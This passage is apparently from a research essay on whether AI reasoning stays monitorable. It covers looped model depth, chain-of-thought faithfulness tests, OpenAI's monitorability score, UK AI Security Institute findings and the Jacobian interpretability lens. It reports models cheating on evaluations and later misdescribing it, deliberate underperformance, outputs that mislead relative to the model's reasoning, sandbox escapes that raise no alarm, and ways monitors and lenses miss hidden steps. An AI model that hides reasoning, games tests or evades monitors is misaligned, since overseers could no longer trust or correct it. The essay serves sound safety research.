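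His argument depends on an expected range that is his own reading of a trend, and on an AISI figure that contamination may have inflated. But his second observation doesn't rely on the horizon. In OpenAI's tests, monitorability fell most where a model might have a reason to hide its reasoning, such as tests involving destructive actions, and hardly at all in some others. Extra depth should make any step easier to leave out, incriminating or not. A loss concentrated in sensitive cases therefore looks more like something the model learned about being monitored, although those tasks may simply need less writing.

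Extra loops might explain the gap in the horizon. In the small transformers that He, Fan and colleagues tested, doubling the number of layers multiplied the number of moves the network could follow silently by nearly four. On the same curve, tripling the layers would multiply it by about eight. If the horizon, measured in minutes of competition mathematics, grew in the same way, which nobody has shown, doubling the depth could account for much of the gap and tripling it could account for all of it.

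There are good reasons to expect less. Those transformers were trained on a single problem and used their depth very efficiently. Qwen3-32B, a far larger general model, could barely follow four moves without writing out its steps, presumably because it lacked training rather than depth. Lack of training may also explain GPT-5.5's mistakes on the look-up chains that Astra followed perfectly, since even ten look-ups should fit comfortably into a network of around a hundred layers. Repeated layers are also probably less useful than new ones.

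### Why a small amount of looping alarmed people

Many of the critics worried more about the next model than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but added that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might". He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood was concerned that OpenAI would now have the option "to massively increase the recurrence". Shlegeris and Pachocki had both put their names to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which urged developers to consider rejecting architectures that hide reasoning.

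Astral Codex Ten sets out the opposing view on Pachocki's behalf, then questions it. On this view, companies have always added layers and nobody objected. GPT-2 had 48 and GPT-3 had 96. If Astra does the equivalent of 180, it should make no difference to a monitor whether OpenAI built 180 separate layers or used loops.

For a single model, this seems right. It is harder to defend as a description of the trend, because Redwood found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood estimates that using loops to double a model's depth equals years of growth at the usual rate. Loops are also easier to add than layers because they need no new weights. However, a model that reasons through very many loops is hard to train, because it cannot learn such reasoning by copying human text. Neel Nanda, an interpretability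 researcher at Google DeepMind, was not very worried about twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he thought the risk of a slide towards many loops was serious.

A ceiling on depth would address this worry even if loops did not contribute to Astra's decline. OpenAI has said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it did not explain how it might define the limit. Redwood Research wants companies to regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

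### What outsiders can tell apart

The public evidence is good enough to rule out the most extreme explanation, that Astra passes activations from token to token as COCONUT does. If it did, it should have little need to write out its reasoning, yet OpenAI easily found mathematics problems for which Astra has to produce thousands of tokens. This finding agrees with Pachocki's statement about depth but does not depend on how he counted.

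A sharper test would use meaningless filler tokens, which give an ordinary or looped transformer almost no extra sequential steps. If a model could carry unreadable results from one token to the next, filler would let it follow a longer chain of look-ups. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence against this ability, since the model might have the extra steps available but not have learned to use them.

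The evidence cannot distinguish a moderate increase in depth from better training, because either would let Astra do more steps without writing them down. The two explanations may also be compatible, since developers add loops to make a model more capable. If OpenAI's loops helped Astra predict text better, then the change in architecture made Astra more intelligent, and both explanations are correct. Redwood calls the cause unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with added depth being a significant contributor. OpenAI's November study also named architecture among the influences on its recent models.

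Korbak and his colleagues may have stronger evidence than they have published that architecture was not responsible. To know this, they would need to have compared Astra with a similar model without loops, and OpenAI has not released such a comparison.

### The comparison that would settle it

A developer would have to vary depth and capability separately.

| Comparison | If depth is the main cause | If capability is the main cause |
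|---|---|---|
| Equal capability, different depth | The deeper model does more silently and writes less | Both models write about as much |
| Equal depth, different capability | Both models write about as much | The more capable model does more silently and writes less |

To compare models at equal capability, the developer could train an ordinary 100-layer model and a looped one with 220 layer-steps on the same text. The loops would probably make the second model better, so the developer would have to make it narrower or stop its training earlier, until both scored equally well when allowed to write out their reasoning. The developer would then give both the same reinforcement learning. To compare models at equal depth, the developer would keep the architecture fixed and train one model on far more text than the other.

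The developer should measure what each model can do without writing out its reasoning, how many steps it leaves out when it is free to write them, and how often a monitor catches its misbehaviour.

It would be best to train all four combinations of low or high depth and low or high capability, because depth and capability may only have a large effect together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak, shallow model has a silent horizon of 4 minutes. Adding depth alone raises it to 5 minutes, and adding capability alone raises it to 9. If the effects multiplied, a strong, deep model would reach about 11 minutes. If that model instead reached 30 minutes, Korbak would be right that loops do little by themselves, and Mowshowitz would be right that intelligence alone cannot explain the jump.

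Training four large models is expensive, so a company might start with a model it already has. Some looped designs can run a variable number of loops. If Astra's design can, OpenAI could run it with fewer loops and repeat its monitorability tests. If monitorability recovered substantially with little loss of accuracy, that would suggest the loops were the cause. If monitorability recovered but accuracy collapsed, the test would show only that the network depends on the number of loops it was trained with.

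Outsiders could try a rougher version with open models. Kimi-K3 uses a component called a Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running summary from token to token and gives the model more depth per layer than an ordinary transformer. Researchers could compare Kimi-K3's silent horizon with that of an equally capable open model of ordinary depth. The two models would also differ in training data and in other ways, so a single pair would prove little, but a consistent difference across many such pairs would be hard to attribute to chance.

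## Whether written reasoning still shows what a model is doing

Despite Astra's jump in silent capability, it and its rivals still write a good deal of reasoning, and their overseers read it. How much the overseers learn depends on whether the text reflects what determines the model's answers and actions. One way to test this is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes. Another is to give the text to a monitor and count how often it draws the right conclusion about what the model did. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second if its answer depends on every step it wrote but the text omits a fact the monitor needed.

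### Changing a written step

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them, then checked whether the answers changed. On many tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did, so faithfulness seemed to fall with size. A year later, Bentham and colleagues repeated the test on three families of models and corrected for each model's bias towards particular answer options. The corrected measure largely tracked accuracy, which left it unclear whether the test measured faithfulness or just ability.

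*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) gives this history and then tests chain-of-thought reliance with a task where every intermediate step has a known correct value. Each problem gives the model the letters A to D in boxes 1 to 4 and a list of swaps. The model writes out the contents of all four boxes after each swap, then gives the final arrangement. Xin gave 1,800 of these problems, with 2 to 24 swaps each, to 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters.

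To test whether the model relied on its written chain, Xin replaced one state with a wrong but possible one and had the model continue from there. Suppose the swaps are 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4. The boxes should read BACD, then BCAD, then DCAB. If Xin changes the second state to DBCA, a model that works from the text will finish with ABCD, while one that has kept track of the swaps silently can still finish with DCAB.

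The table shows the results for the Qwen3 models after post-training. Guessing would give the right arrangement 4.2% of the time.

| Model size (parameters) | Answer follows the edit | Same, where the model's own earlier steps were right | Right answer without written steps, 2 swaps | Right answer without written steps, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 44% | 9% | 4% |
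| 1.7 billion | 85% | 86% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 100% | 58% | 4% |

Larger models' answers followed the edit more often, and the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same pattern. Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their written steps and that capability drives most of the increase. Across all the models, how often a model's answers followed the edit correlated at 0.99 with how accurate its own steps were.

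Such a close correlation is also a reason for doubt, because a model counts as following the edit only if it carries out the remaining swaps correctly. A small model might work from the false state, make a mistake two swaps later and be counted as not following. In one comparison, Xin includes only problems where the model's own earlier steps were right, which removes part of this effect but not the mistakes a model makes after the edit. How often models went back to the true arrangement is easier to interpret, and no model did so in more than 6% of runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models up to 14 billion parameters work from what they have written on this task, but weaker evidence that the larger ones do so more.

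Xin's results and Lanham's can both be right because they come from tasks of different difficulty. If a model can solve a problem without written reasoning, it may give the right answer whatever it writes, and a larger model can solve more problems that way. On the box problems, no model could manage four swaps without writing, so correct answers depended on the written steps. This begins to change in the two-swap column, where the largest Qwen3 model solved 58% of the problems without writing any steps.

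The kind of edit matters too. In another study that Xin discusses, larger models lost less accuracy when researchers put errors into their mathematical reasoning. An arithmetic error usually contradicts numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can notice it and recalculate. A false but possible arrangement of boxes doesn't look wrong, and the model would have to redo every swap silently to correct it. Some of the mistakes inserted in the 2023 study may have been the kind that a better model corrects.

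These results don't cover the models that worry overseers most. Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and did not test models that have learned to reason at length. Astra followed chains of ten look-ups without writing out the steps and made no errors, so it could probably handle more than four swaps that way too. Xin recommends tracking how accurately models solve short problems without written reasoning, because a model should start to rely less on the text once it no longer needs it.

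### Scoring what a monitor can tell

A model's written reasoning can determine its answer and still leave out something that influenced it. According to research that Xin reviews, a hint in the prompt can steer a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Among twelve open-weight reasoning models, training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model disclosed using a hint.

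OpenAI researchers proposed a way to measure such omissions in the December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. They score a monitor by multiplying two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of cases with some property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of cases without that property that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 90% of runs with cheating and leaves 80% of runs without cheating unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

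More familiar measures would make it hard to compare models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest ones has a score of 0.98 however common cheating is. F1, a standard measure, combines the share of cheating runs caught with the share of flags that are correct. The same monitor's F1 is 0.99 if half of the runs involve cheating but 0.66 if one in a hundred does, so a model that cheats less would look harder to monitor.

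The researchers also need to know the truth about each run, and they have three ways of establishing it.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options until researchers add a note saying that a professor chose D. The model then follows the note 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, so it picks D in 85% of runs instead of 25%. Nobody can tell which individual answers the note caused, but the 60-point increase means the note caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the D answers. A monitor that attributes at least that share to the note gets the full true-positive score. This standard is lenient, since the note actually caused 94% of the D answers in this example.

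A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Physicists listed the three routes to the answer, each of which uses a recognised result such as the Lorentz factor. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor has to find that route in the text. These tests measure only true positives, because a model that gets the answer wrong may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

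An outcome-property test relies on behaviour that researchers can check directly. For instance, they give the model a coding task that nobody could complete honestly. If the code passes anyway, the model must have tampered with the tests, and the monitor has to find evidence of the tampering.

None of these tests requires the text to report everything the network did. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. This depends on the monitor knowing what the model left out, and a highly capable model may leave out steps that are obvious to it but not to its overseers.

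### Effects of length, size and training

When OpenAI applied these tests to its 2025 models, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought also did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. But when a model's tools failed and it claimed to have finished the task anyway, the monitor often missed the lie, probably because such a lie needs no reasoning. Scores were also very low on a test of whether a model judges a personal dispute more kindly when the user is involved.

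OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", produced more text for monitors to read. This raised monitorability, most of all for models that had reasoned briefly. Monitors got less information when they saw the model's reply but not the reasoning behind it. The method is promising because an overseer can save it for cases that look suspicious, but OpenAI tested it on models up to GPT-5 Thinking, and Astra may add less when questioned.

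To study the effect of model size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models, using up to about 100 times as much computing power for some as for others, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that reached the same accuracy. A large model that reasons briefly can often match the accuracy of a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI found that the smaller model was easier to monitor because it had to write out more of its reasoning.

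The extra text costs money and may make the user wait longer for an answer. If the cost of a token is proportional to a model's size, a model one tenth as large that writes 15 times as many tokens costs 1.5 times as much to run. A developer could instead spend that money letting the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the small one. OpenAI calls this lost capability a monitorability tax, a term its researchers had used earlier for the benefits a developer gives up by not training on the chain of thought.

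This is some of the best evidence for the argument from capability, because it compares models with the same later training. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The larger models were also deeper, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and depth. Switching to a smaller model also works only on tasks that the smaller model can do, so it is not an option for a company that wants the hardest work its best model can do.

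OpenAI's evidence on reinforcement learning came from two training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at the start of both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the second. Monitorability mostly followed the length of the reasoning. If reinforcement learning affects monitorability mainly through length, a developer that penalises long reasoning could cause an otherwise harmless stage of training to reduce monitorability. This concern may apply to Astra, which writes less than its predecessors.

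*Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines this stage of training more closely in two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the gain came early. Training on mathematics raised the average score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 over the next 500. The results also depended heavily on the kind of training data. Exercises in following detailed instructions raised the score by 0.17 in the first phase, and adding them after other training raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.42 to 0.57. When the larger model trained only on science questions, its reasoning became harder to monitor on code.

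The results are evidence against any simple rule that greater capability makes a model's reasoning either harder or easier to read. In the smaller model, better performance went with higher monitorability in mathematics but often with lower monitorability in other subjects. In the larger model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in code. But both are small models, studied at successive stages of one kind of training, so the results provide little evidence about a change in pretraining as large as the one behind Astra.

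In the same study, as monitorability rose, the models drew more on the prompt while writing their reasoning, and often drew less on the reasoning while producing the answer. The reasoning apparently became a better guide to the answer even though the answer did not depend on it more. This may not be a problem for oversight as long as the reasoning keeps predicting what the model does. But reasoning that does not influence the decision could stop predicting it in an unfamiliar situation, and a test on familiar tasks would not reveal this.

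### What the 2026 models reveal unprompted

A good way to test a model's ordinary behaviour is to give it a task without mentioning hiding, then read its reasoning when it breaks the rules. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from cybersecurity tests in which models had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated systems. It ran each of five models 475 times. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Some models searched for answers online, and others attacked the system running the test. The true rates may be higher because the institute relied partly on an automated monitor that could have missed cases.

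The models often did not reason about cheating in their chains of thought. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some wrote almost nothing for the step in question. Others considered whether the action was cheating and did it anyway. When the institute asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. All five models came before Astra, so none of this required its ability to reason silently. Searching for an answer online takes very little reasoning, so even a model that needs text for hard problems can do it without comment.

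The rate of cheating did not rise with capability. The institute attributes the rate largely to how developers train and align their models, which fits the argument from choices. These results don't establish how capability affects how often models explain their cheating.

**Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.** OpenAI compared two generations more directly and reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. This was true even when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, and the difference was greatest on tasks where a model might have something to hide.

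OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the company's simulation of internal coding tasks. The two findings are hard to interpret together because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of its misbehaviour the monitor notices. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways the count could fall by half.

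| Model, per set of tasks | Misbehaves | Flagged | Missed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Later model that behaves better and is as easy to monitor | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Later model that behaves the same and is harder to monitor | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Later model that has lost only misbehaviour the monitor could see | 60 | 40 | 20 | 67% |

The last row is plausible because developers use monitors to find misbehaviour and then train it away. The model would be safer and its remaining misbehaviour harder to catch, but the number of missed cases would be the same. Astra could fall anywhere among these rows. Its monitors can use actions as well as text, so a change in what it writes need not have reduced the number of flags to the same degree. To find out where Astra falls, OpenAI would need to count misbehaviour without relying on the monitor,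 for example by having people review a random sample of runs.

Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's, especially about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. In outside testing of an early Mythos model, Mythos Preview, AISI found that it was significantly more likely to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 did not seem to do this. In those cases Mythos Preview's written reasoning was still revealing, because an overseer who read only the output would have come away with a false impression that the reasoning could correct.

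Google DeepMind says that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, according to Davies and Bearman. It also describes the model's chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". If both statements are accurate, monitoring can get harder without signs of garbled text or deliberate concealment, perhaps because the model writes down less.

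Reports of this kind from three companies make it less likely that the decline comes from a mistake peculiar to OpenAI. They do not show that capability alone is responsible, because the companies also compete on the same benchmarks, use broadly similar training and face the same pressure to use fewer tokens. Each company runs different private tests, so nobody can say which model has had the largest decline.

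### The UK institute's December report

The UK institute, an outside body that tests several companies' models before release, can see more of the pattern. In May 2026, it warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports what the institute had found since then. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

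凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Astra's system card gave an earlier estimate of 30.9 minutes, which is also well above the previous best. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

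In the most weakly protected of the institute's simulated sandboxes, where the monitors did not read reasoning, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. If overseers learn less from a model's actions as well as from its written reasoning, they cannot use one to make up for the other.

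Most of these figures measure what models can do when instructed, so they are evidence that a model could hide more of its reasoning. The institute gives no data on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also defines monitorability more broadly than OpenAI's score does, to include actions, outputs and any other available evidence. The report therefore supports the claim that oversight in general is getting harder more directly than the claim that the chain of thought has become less informative. The institute still considers monitors useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

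Pachocki and his colleagues make a similar forecast in OpenAI's November study, also from indirect evidence. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they scale, based on silent capability and controllability. Controllability is an uncertain guide. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depends on which kind of control and which monitoring test the researchers choose.

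### Garbled and compressed text

A chain of thought can also contain the relevant information in a form that readers can't use. The evidence on this is more mixed than the evidence on monitorability. OpenAI's o3 wrote strange passages in 2025. OpenAI's next few models were easier to read, but the UK institute then found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Google's description of Argon suggests that a very capable model's reasoning need not become harder to read.

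A penalty on long reasoning gives a model an incentive to use shorthand, and *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that having to fit the reasoning into a limited context does too. Even without an incentive, random variation in training could cause the wording to drift slowly.

OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained a model the size of o4-mini to write uninformative reasoning, to see whether their tests could detect it. They rewarded the model for reasoning that a monitor would find hard to use to predict its later actions. At first, the model mostly wrote less. After the length settled, monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought ended up as a single filler word such as "Weasel". The researchers think a hidden code is unlikely but could not rule one out entirely. Monitorability scores fell sharply, so the tests can detect at least a crude loss of meaning.

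A second model learned to avoid mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on its reward. Its score fell slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training. If a developer accidentally put this sort of pressure on a model, a few tests could easily miss it.

The researchers argue that their score accounts for odd language automatically, because if strange wording hides relevant information, the monitor will make more mistakes and the score will fall. This is true for the monitor they use, but that monitor was always an OpenAI language model. They acknowledge that it may understand other OpenAI models unusually well because the models share habits of expression. Shorthand could therefore become unreadable to people while their score stayed high. The legibility score that Davies and Bearman propose would help because it rates how easily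 a person can follow the text. It would also matter after an incident, when human investigators have to work out what happened and may not want to trust another model's paraphrase.

For the same reason, compressed text can be harmless in one setting and serious in another. If a model writes "cf. prev, same fix" during routine debugging, a reader with the rest of the transcript can probably work out what it means. If it writes the same words before changing a security setting, the overseer needs to know exactly which fix that is and why the model is applying it.

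### Comparing one generation with the next

A newer model may score lower because the test, the monitor or the model's job has changed. To compare Astra fairly with Sol, or either with a successor, researchers would have to hold constant several factors that the published comparisons often let vary.

Researchers comparing models should use the same monitor for each, with the same reasoning effort and information. OpenAI found that more capable monitors generally did better, and that reasoning for longer helped a monitor more when it could read the chain of thought. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable. *Monitoring Monitorability* used GPT-5 Thinking as its usual monitor, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* used a much smaller Qwen model. Ideally, researchers would also repeat the comparison with a monitor from another company, in case the usual one shares a dialect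 with the models it reads.

The tests also need enough cases in which the model actually does what the monitor is looking for. In one of OpenAI's tests, a prompt warned the model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons, and the monitor had to detect deliberate underperformance. The monitor's scores seemed to collapse late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later showed that the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose. On some questions, it made more mistakes with the warning than without it by chance. The test counted these as deliberate, but the monitor found no evidence of intent because there was none to find.

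The corrected method samples each question 30 times with the warning and 30 times without. It uses 60% of the samples to check whether the warning had an effect and scores the monitor on the rest, so that chance variation that gets a question included cannot also inflate its result. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than a tenth of the questions passed this check, so the method gives no score. As models become better behaved, more tests may give no usable result. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in real use.

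Reasoning length is harder to control for because there is no single right way to match it. Astra usually writes less than Sol at the same effort setting, so comparing them there shows how much an overseer loses when a company upgrades. Comparing them at equal length shows whether the same amount of text is as informative as before. OpenAI did this on its health questions and still found Astra harder to monitor. Matching models by accuracy, as OpenAI did in its experiment on size, shows whether a developer could have had the same performance with more readable reasoning. If a model looks worse at equal effort but no different at equal length, asking it to write more might be enough to fix the problem.

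*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a reasonably careful comparison between a model named Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash, which is similar in size, exposes its full chain of thought and can run at several levels of effort. The report uses OpenAI's score and, like the corrected method, selects questions with one set of the model's responses and scores the monitor on another. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and on a science test with an encoded hint. However, the two models date from about the same period, so the comparison does not show whether there is a trend over time.

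Researchers would need two sets of tasks to account for difficulty. If they keep the tasks the same, each generation finds them easier, needs less text for them and will tend to score lower. A fixed set is the right comparison for a harmful act that stays equally simple however capable the model becomes, but its scores could fall steadily even if models explained their hardest work as fully as ever. Xin's results suggest that what matters is how hard a task is for the particular model, so researchers would need to make the second set harder for each generation, until the model fails about half of it without writing out its reasoning. If a newer model scored lower only on the fixed set, readable reasoning would be disappearing from easy tasks but surviving on hard ones. If it also scored lower on the second set, giving models longer and harder work would not be enough to keep their reasoning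 readable.

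## Whether tools that read internal states keep pace

If interpretability tools improved as quickly as models' ability to reason silently, overseers could see most of a model's steps even if it wrote few of them down. The Jacobian lens can already recover some silent steps from 2025 models. Whether such tools will recover as much from stronger models depends on how the tools work and what they miss.

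### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words a model would become more likely to output if one of its activations changed slightly.

A small nudge to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t in the text changes what the network computes afterwards, at that position and at every later one. The change in the final layer's vector at a later position t′ is roughly the nudge multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Each entry is how much one number in the final vector changes per unit increase in one number in the earlier vector.

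A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix up two things. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" pushes the model towards answering "8", but in most other texts it has no such effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over a thousand passages of ordinary text, and over all pairs of positions in each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Effects that belong to one context largely cancel out, and the pattern's general tendency to make the model say "spider" remains. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last step:

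lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the fixed matrix that scores every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the last step directly to the activation. This works only if a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the final one. Suppose a toy network has an activation of (3, 1) in a middle layer. Its final layer uses the first number as the score for "table" and the second as the score for "spider", and its later layers usually halve the first number and double the second. The logit lens would output "table", because 3 is larger than 1. The Jacobian lens would first convert the activation to (1.5, 2) and output "spider". In Claude, the two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian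 lens gives sensible words where the logit lens gives fragments.

A third tool, the tuned lens, also applies a correction at each layer, but its developers train that correction to predict the model's final output. It tends to show the answer long before the model has computed it, so it often misses the intermediate steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers can also use the Jacobian lens's vectors to change what a model does, which the two older lenses are much less suited to.

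### The J-space

The lens gives each token its own vector at each layer. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, some combination of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest point to it in that set.

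That part holds less than a tenth of the variance in the activations, but one experiment shows how much of the model's silent reasoning depends on it. The researchers took 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, such as a country. Without using the lens, they built a pattern for that fact by averaging the model's activations over different prompts that implied it. They then split the pattern into two parts, the J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance, and the rest. They swapped each part for the corresponding part of another fact's pattern.

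| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens's own vectors for the two facts | 60% |
| The J-space part of the pattern | 61% |
| The rest of the pattern | 28% |
| The rest of the pattern, with the fact's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

Most of the silent step's effect on the answer went through the small part that the lens can read. Even the larger part, which the lens can't read, worked mainly by putting the fact back into the J-space at a later layer, since its effect nearly disappeared when the researchers prevented that.

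The table also limits what an overseer can conclude, because about four in ten swaps failed even with the lens's own vectors. In a related test, swaps worked well for countries and poorly for number words, and they failed most often where the original concept had barely registered in the lens. The lens may be missing part of the computation, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because it represents them with patterns that don't match the lens's vectors for number words.

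### Several silent steps in a row

The lens can sometimes follow a whole calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49. In the lens's list, 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. When the researchers altered activations at different depths, they found that the steps mattered to the answer at the same depths where the lens had shown them.

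On a set of 50 questions with one unstated step, researchers swapped the model's internal pattern for that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are Anthropic's small, medium and large models of that generation. The swap could work without the model using the step if the pattern already contained a trace of the answer. For example, the pattern for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", its number of legs. But swapping the intermediate fact had its effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model was using the fact before it had the answer.

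These figures come closest to testing whether the lens keeps up with capability, and they are somewhat encouraging because the success rate did not fall as the models got larger. The gap between Haiku and the other two models is only eight questions out of 50, which could be chance. The researchers say they do not know how the J-space scales with model size. All three models predate Astra's jump in silent capability, so their results can't show whether the lens would have kept up with it.

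The deletion experiment shows in more detail which abilities depend on the J-space. The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen kinds of task after removing ten patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. They did this in three bands of layers, each wider than the last. Even with the widest band, the model did almost as well as before at judging sentiment, finding an answer in a passage and spotting ungrammatical sentences. Its performance at solving analogies, decoding simple ciphers and translating fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

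The result most relevant to overseers is that, on school mathematics problems, the deletion hurt Sonnet's performance much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues infer that writing puts on the page what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If the reverse is also true, a model that stops writing down its steps will hold more of them in the J-space, where overseers might find them with the lens.

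But some computations never appear in the lens. Claude keeps a running count of the characters in a line so that it can break lines of text at the right width. While Claude is just continuing a passage, no number appears in the lens, and changing the lens's number patterns does not move the line break. If someone asks for the count, the number appears and the same change alters the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call computations like the line break automatic, and they warn that a misbehaviour might also become automatic if training reinforces it enough. A developer that rewards fast, unwritten answers could therefore move reasoning out of the text and later into computations the lens cannot detect.

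### What averaging leaves out

The lens gives clear results because it averages, and two groups have examined what the averaging loses. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, argue that the lens preferentially finds what they call coherent features. These are directions in which a small nudge grows as it passes through the layers and has a similar effect wherever it occurs. When they changed how coherent certain features were in small test problems, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. They take no position on whether such features form a workspace, but their theory can explain the earlier results without assuming one.

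Suppose one pattern raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, while another pattern raises it by 0.5 in every context. The first pattern's effect is four times as large in any given context, but it averages to zero, so the lens would show only the second. A step whose meaning depends heavily on context could therefore be important to the model's answer and still be nearly invisible to overseers who rely on the lens.

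Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) find in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the same average mostly reflects a few concepts that the model will use soon. Anthropic computed its standard version from passages of only 128 tokens, so the average leaves out any effect that comes later than that. This doesn't matter for a question about spiders, but it may for an agent that settles on a plan early in a task and carries it out thousands of tokens later. Yan and colleagues propose a correction that makes the lens better at recovering the right intermediate concepts, so part of the loss comes from the present method and could shrink.

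The lens also doesn't show how its words fit together. A readout containing "backup", "delete" and "before" would not show whether the model intends to back up a file before deleting it or to delete the file before anyone backs it up. Because the lens handles only single tokens, it shows only the fragment "black" when a model considers blackmail.

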